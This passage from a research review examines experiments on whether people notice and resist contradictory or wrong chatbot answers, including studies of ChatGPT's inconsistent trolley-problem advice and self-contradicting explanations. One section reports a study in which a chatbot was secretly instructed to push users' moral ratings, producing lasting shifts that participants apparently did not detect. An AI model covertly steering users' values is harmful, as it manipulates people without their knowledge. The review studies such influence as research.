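Interviews have a similar gap. Li and colleagues recruited people who had used DeepSeek for divination consistently for three months, or who had some experience of it and joined in discussions online, so anyone who tried it twice and stopped was unlikely to be included. Prock and colleagues struggled to recruit because most of the forum moderators they approached never replied, and most who did refused. Ling and colleagues caution that people may understate how much they rely on AI, and many of their interviewees had not kept their old conversations. Chat logs, studied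 with the users' consent, would show how often people repeat a question and whether they stop after a contradictory answer or a pleasant one.

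## Experiments on whether people notice contradictory answers

Experiments can show more than posts and interviews about how people react to contradictory answers, because researchers can decide who sees a contradiction and record what those people do next. Whether people notice a contradiction depends largely on what they are shown. Someone who asks a chatbot once sees only one of several possible answers, with no sign that asking again might have produced the opposite. A careful reader could catch a contradiction within a single answer, and a conflict between answers shown side by side is hard to miss.

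### One answer that could have gone the other way

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording a little. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They kept three answers of each kind and, a week later, showed one to each participant in an online experiment in the United States.

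Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants read advice attributed to ChatGPT, and others read the same text attributed to a "moral advisor". The experiment had 24 conditions, combining two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer.

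The advice changed judgements in both dilemmas. On the bridge, 63% of people thought it right to push the stranger if ChatGPT had advised it, compared with 25% if ChatGPT had advised against it. When the advice was attributed to the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. ChatGPT's advice shifted judgements by 5.4 standard errors on the bridge and 3.8 at the switch. The evidence was weaker for the switch but still clear, because a shift of more than 2 standard errors seldom arises by chance. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no statistically significant difference in either dilemma.

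Nobody in this experiment could have noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself, because each person saw only one answer. They could have noticed its influence on them, but 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That could be true. If advice only ever pushes people towards what it recommends, the gap between 63% and 25% means that 38% of people would have given whichever answer ChatGPT recommended. On average, half of them would have given that answer without the advice. So ChatGPT may have changed the minds of only about 19%, and the other 81% could truthfully have said that it made no difference.

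Better evidence comes from the judgements that people said they would have made without advice. These depended on which advice they had read, in both dilemmas and for both sources, which suggests that people could not fully discount it. The gap between people given opposite advice was significantly smaller than in their actual judgements only for the moral advisor's advice on the bridge dilemma. Krügel and colleagues conclude that participants adopted ChatGPT's random position as their own. Only 67% of participants thought the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

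The size of the effect is less certain than these figures imply. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 (41%) who could later identify both the source and the direction of the advice. This filter could exaggerate the influence of advice if people remember advice better when they agree with it. Suppose the advice changes nobody's mind, half of all people approve of the sacrifice, and 50% of people pass the memory check if the advice matched their view, but only 30% if it did not. Then 40% pass overall, about the same as in the study. Among them, 62.5% of those advised in favour approve, compared with 37.5% of those advised against, a gap of 25 points due to memory alone. The real gaps in the bridge dilemma were 38 and 55 points, so selective memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it.

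A Japanese follow-up suggests the same. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, first asked 111 people for their judgements without advice, which the original experiment had not done. Of these, 50.5% approved of throwing the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. A few weeks later, 1,814 other people received advice written by GPT-4 and attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed judgements about throwing the switch but had no significant effect on judgements about pushing the stranger.

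Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little effect on judgements based on strong negative feelings, and that Japanese people may be especially hard to persuade in such cases. But Ikeda analysed everyone who answered, including any who had skimmed or forgotten the advice, and this lack of a filter may partly explain the difference between the studies.

Ikeda also tested other decisions, including a choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Most people without advice chose the woman. Advice to choose the man persuaded some people, while advice to choose the woman had little effect. People who generally find decisions difficult were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer, but trust in AI made no detectable difference.

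### Advice without reasons

A chatbot gives fluent arguments for whichever side it takes, so the arguments might be what persuades people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 people who had passed the same memory check. They reused two of the answers from December 2022 and showed half of the participants only the recommendation, without the supporting sentences. All participants judged the bridge version.

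| Advice on the bridge | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Removing the reasons from the advice made no significant difference to its influence in any of the four comparisons, although participants rated advice with reasons as more plausible. The researchers suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice that lets them escape one.

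They also argue that people justified their choice afterwards. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower, but the advice itself more plausible, than people who thought it came from a moral advisor. When the advice included reasons, its average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 when attributed to ChatGPT and 3.79 when attributed to the moral advisor, although the text was identical. On this account, people who could not justify their choice by ChatGPT's moral authority justified it by the plausibility of the advice. The ratings also fit another explanation, which is that people may expect less of a chatbot and so be more impressed by the same paragraph.

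Either way, a user who got the opposite recommendation might have found that plausible too, and would have had no reason to ask again.

The effects of a chatbot's moral advice can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if their rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with ratings that it had tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to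 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed about the same.

People liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not realise what the persuasive chatbot was doing. The evidence is indirect, since people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. Some of the shift in ratings may also have happened without persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people are asked again. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because the average rating there was already near the middle. However, the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

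### Whether experience with an adviser helps

People who see one answer at a time might still learn from a series of answers that an adviser is unreliable. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of their first paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl doubted that users would discover ChatGPT's inconsistency this way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested a related question, whether people notice that an adviser's answers are wrong.

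Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each had two options, and people in a preliminary study got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. The fifth conversation measured how much participants trusted it after that.

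When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

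These assistants contradicted what the participants believed, often on questions the participants had felt sure about, but did not contradict themselves. Even these disagreements were not enough of a warning when nobody told the participants who was right. A user gets less warning when a chatbot takes opposite sides in conversations with different people.

### A contradiction inside one answer

A single answer can contradict itself. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 American adults each answered eight two-option questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI system. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

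The researchers found that three of the 12 explanations ChatGPT had written in support of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

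| What came with the wrong answer | Agreed with it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation that contradicted itself | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| An explanation that did not | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| No explanation | 73.2% | 26.8% |

The two columns show the same result, since anyone who rejected a wrong answer to a two-option question was left with the right one. Contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but seven in ten still agreed with an answer that its own explanation disproved, close to the share who agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation. People also rated the self-contradictory explanations only slightly lower as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59.

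The comparison between the first two rows is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. They happened to occur in three explanations, each tied to a particular question, and people may have known more about those three topics. One question was whether the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young. Someone who already knew that echidnas lay eggs could reject the wrong answer without noticing that Theta's explanation mentioned echidnas.

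Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) fixed this problem in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In August 2025 they gave 604 American adults eight questions of the same kind and randomly varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether its explanation contradicted itself. For instance, Theta might say that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then add that the authorities had banned diving there. People agreed with 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the inconsistent ones. The effect was larger than in the earlier experiment, but people still agreed with most of the inconsistent answers.

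Before seeing the questions, some participants watched one of three five-minute videos, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, while others watched none. The videos did not change how often people agreed with Theta overall, but people who watched the machine video agreed with only 57.1% of Theta's inconsistent answers. That video explained how a model generates text, which may have made contradictions seem less like accidental slips.

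Chen and colleagues' random design put contradictions in right and wrong answers equally often, so a contradiction gave no clue about whether the answer was right. In the earlier experiment, where contradictions arose on their own, they occurred in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. The sample is small, and the prompts told ChatGPT which answer to defend, which may encourage contradictions when the answer is false. But if the pattern holds more widely, a reader who spots a contradiction in ordinary use has a better reason to reject the answer than Chen's participants did.

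### What people did when ChatGPT changed its answer

The 2025 paper on reliance also describes 16 people who thought aloud while they used ChatGPT-4o, the latest version in June 2024, to answer three questions each. In their 48 first attempts, ChatGPT's first reply was wrong 13 times, and the participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of those cases.

ChatGPT sometimes contradicted itself within a reply or changed its answer when people repeated a question or challenged it. People who noticed often asked more questions to settle the matter. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla unveiled its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates led to opposite answers. The participant checked individual facts with ChatGPT over three more rounds and reached the right answer. Another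 participant had praised one of ChatGPT's explanations as good enough to hand in as homework. This participant lost trust when ChatGPT's answers to a different question varied, and submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's.

In the second half of each session, people tried the questions again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and in the other three they moved from a wrong answer to a right one. In two of those three, ChatGPT had corrected itself. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Across both halves, participants submitted a right answer 11 times although ChatGPT had given a wrong one. They had checked a source in seven of these cases, and in the other four they had used methods such as asking repeatedly about one piece of information.

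Sixteen people are too few to estimate rates reliably, but the recordings show that those who noticed a change in ChatGPT's answer tended to act on it, which counts of agreement cannot show.

### Several answers side by side

A person who asks again usually has to remember the first answer or scroll back to it. Lee, Son and colleagues avoided this in *One vs. Many* (2024) by showing people several answers at once. They first collected 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT 3.5. Some pairs came from asking the same question twice, and others from rephrasing it or asking for confirmation. The most common difference was that one answer merely paraphrased the other. The answers could also differ in how many supporting details they gave, which details they gave, how far they expanded on them, or what their main answer was. A reader comparing two answers therefore has to pick out the differences that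 matter from many that do not.

In the main experiment, 252 British and American participants read one, two or three passages from a fictional assistant about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer in the study was the United Kingdom. Some passages named it and others named Germany, and the researchers edited them to be otherwise alike. Eighteen people saw each of the 14 possible arrangements of right and wrong passages. Participants gave their own answer before reading and could not search for information.

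People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower than people whose passages agreed, but the two groups had about the same average score on three comprehension questions. A gain in comprehension from conflict appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct and whether a correct one came first. Even then, the gain was significant among people who read two passages but not among those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that a conflict between two passages makes people read more carefully, while three passages are too many to compare. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one question and one set of passages.

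People's changes of mind are more informative. The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the AI's answer, or from its majority answer if the passages conflicted.

| Passages | AI's main answer | Adopted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | Right | 36 of 38 |
| One, or several that agreed | Wrong | 18 of 19 |
| Two against one | Right | 27 of 38 |
| Two against one | Wrong | 11 of 16 |

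When the passages conflicted, the share of people who adopted the AI's answer fell from 95% to 70%. That was an improvement, since a two-to-one split deserves no more confidence than a single answer. But people followed a wrong majority about as often as a right one, so the contradiction made them more cautious without making them better at telling which passage to believe. One participant felt confident because Germany came up in two of the three passages, which is the same majority rule the "Great Plan" gives for three diviners. Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that matched what they already thought.

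In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman showed 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten plain answers at once, and ten answers with similar passages marked in colour. Ratings of trust, effort and how human the AI seemed did not differ significantly between the three formats, though a study this small would detect only large differences.

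One question was a puzzle that asked which of three women has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa. Of the ten plain answers, only two named Clarissa. The other eight began by naming Keira, who as the oldest cannot have an elder brother, so a majority vote would have picked her. Several of the eight went on to say that Keira's brother must be younger, and anyone who read that reasoning could have seen that it contradicted the answer. Several participants pointed out that the answers differed.

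Another participant, who had asked who invented the light bulb, took the differences among the ten answers as a good sign. The model seemed knowledgeable to them because it was "providing more facts, whether some of the facts are true or not". But they said that frequent disagreement on an obscure topic would lower their trust. Differences counted against the model when they looked like conflicts, but not when they looked like additional detail. Mambila diviners similarly read most conflicting results as parts of one fuller answer.

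### Noticing a change of style

Other kinds of inconsistency besides contradiction also affect trust. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) report a laboratory experiment in which 31 engineering graduate students at Purdue University answered verbal reasoning questions like those in graduate admission tests. The students believed that they were using a chatbot, but the researchers sent the replies themselves from a script. Some replies were short bullet points with ticks and crosses, some ran to four or five paragraphs, some were badly ordered and some were vague. Every student saw all four styles.

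Students who said they had noticed more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.62) and to their learning (0.50). But the amount of inconsistency they reported was almost unrelated to how many questions they got right (0.07). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency threatens trust more than performance, and that users may abandon a tool that still helps them.

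The first correlation is partly built into the survey, which asked whether inconsistencies had affected the students' trust, because students who had noticed none could hardly say yes. With 31 students, the true correlation with accuracy could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. The researchers varied the style and clarity of the replies but not their factual correctness, so the study provides no evidence about factual contradictions. The finding does suggest that a change in length or layout can look like unreliability to users of a real chatbot. Judge Newsom had a similar reaction when Claude's second answer was shorter and in a different order.

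Every student saw all four styles, but when asked how often they had noticed inconsistency, they gave an average answer of 1.97 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). When asked what had made the replies harder to understand, 25 of the 29 students who answered picked poor structure and 14 picked inconsistency.

### The models behind the answers

The experiments with contradictory answers all drew on old models, or on no model at all.

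| Study | People analysed | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, 2023 | 767 | ChatGPT, December 2022 |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,269 | The same ChatGPT answers |
| Lee and colleagues | 252 | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, 2023 |
| Ikeda | 1,814 with advice | GPT-4 |
| Swoopes and colleagues | 19 | GPT-4 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 308 | GPT-4o, mid-2024 |
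| Chen and colleagues | 604 | GPT-4o |
| Srinivasaprasad and colleagues | 31 | Researchers' script |

Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a replication. It found the same pattern a year later with new participants, but still used answers from GPT-4o. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026, which would probably give fewer contradictory answers. In their second paper, Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. They expected it to recognise everyday moral problems less reliably because these are subtler.

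The findings about readers still apply as models change, because how people respond to a contradiction depends more on the contradiction than on the model that produced it. But the contradictions that better models still produce may be harder to spot than a sentence that puts Brazil's share of a continent's population at more than two thirds and then at half. People have also had more practice with chatbots since 2022, but Jones and colleagues' results, published in November 2026, suggest that practice has not made them wary.

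### Failing to notice and explaining away

People may accept an answer that contradicts itself for at least three reasons. They may have missed the contradiction. They may have noticed it but explained it away, as Garfinkel's students did, and kept trusting the adviser. Or they may have noticed it and trusted the adviser less, but accepted the answer because they had nothing better.

We cannot separate these reasons by counting how often people agree. Suppose a share $n$ of the people who would otherwise have accepted an answer notice the contradiction, and a share $r$ of those who notice reject the answer. Agreement then falls by the fraction $n \times r$. In Chen and colleagues' experiment it fell from 85.2% to 62.3%, a drop of about 27%. That could mean that 27% noticed and all of them rejected the answer, or that everyone noticed and 27% rejected it. The 16% drop in the earlier experiment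 with Theta is just as ambiguous. The machine video increased the drop to 35%, but it could have done so by making people read more closely or by making them more likely to reject an answer once they noticed a contradiction.

In the experiment with 308 people, 19 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. Lee's participants could compare the passages directly, and many remarked on the conflict. Most of these took it as a sign that the AI did not understand the subject, while others thought its reasoning was sound anyway. Some said that it had become confused or had retrieved the wrong information, as a person or a search engine might. Lee and colleagues note that these participants missed the real explanation, which is that a model picks its words partly by chance.

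That kind of mistake matters because it changes what people expect from asking again. A second attempt might fix the problem for good if the AI retrieved one bad document, but it is just another random draw if chance chose the answer. Users who blamed a technical fault for the changing fortunes DeepSeek told them reasoned as if asking again could fix the problem.

An experiment could separate the reasons by having the software highlight the two conflicting sentences for one group. If this sharply reduced agreement, most people in the ordinary group must have missed the contradiction, but if agreement barely changed, they had probably seen it and carried on. Asking people afterwards how much they trust the adviser would then show which of them had explained the contradiction away and which had agreed only because they had no alternative.
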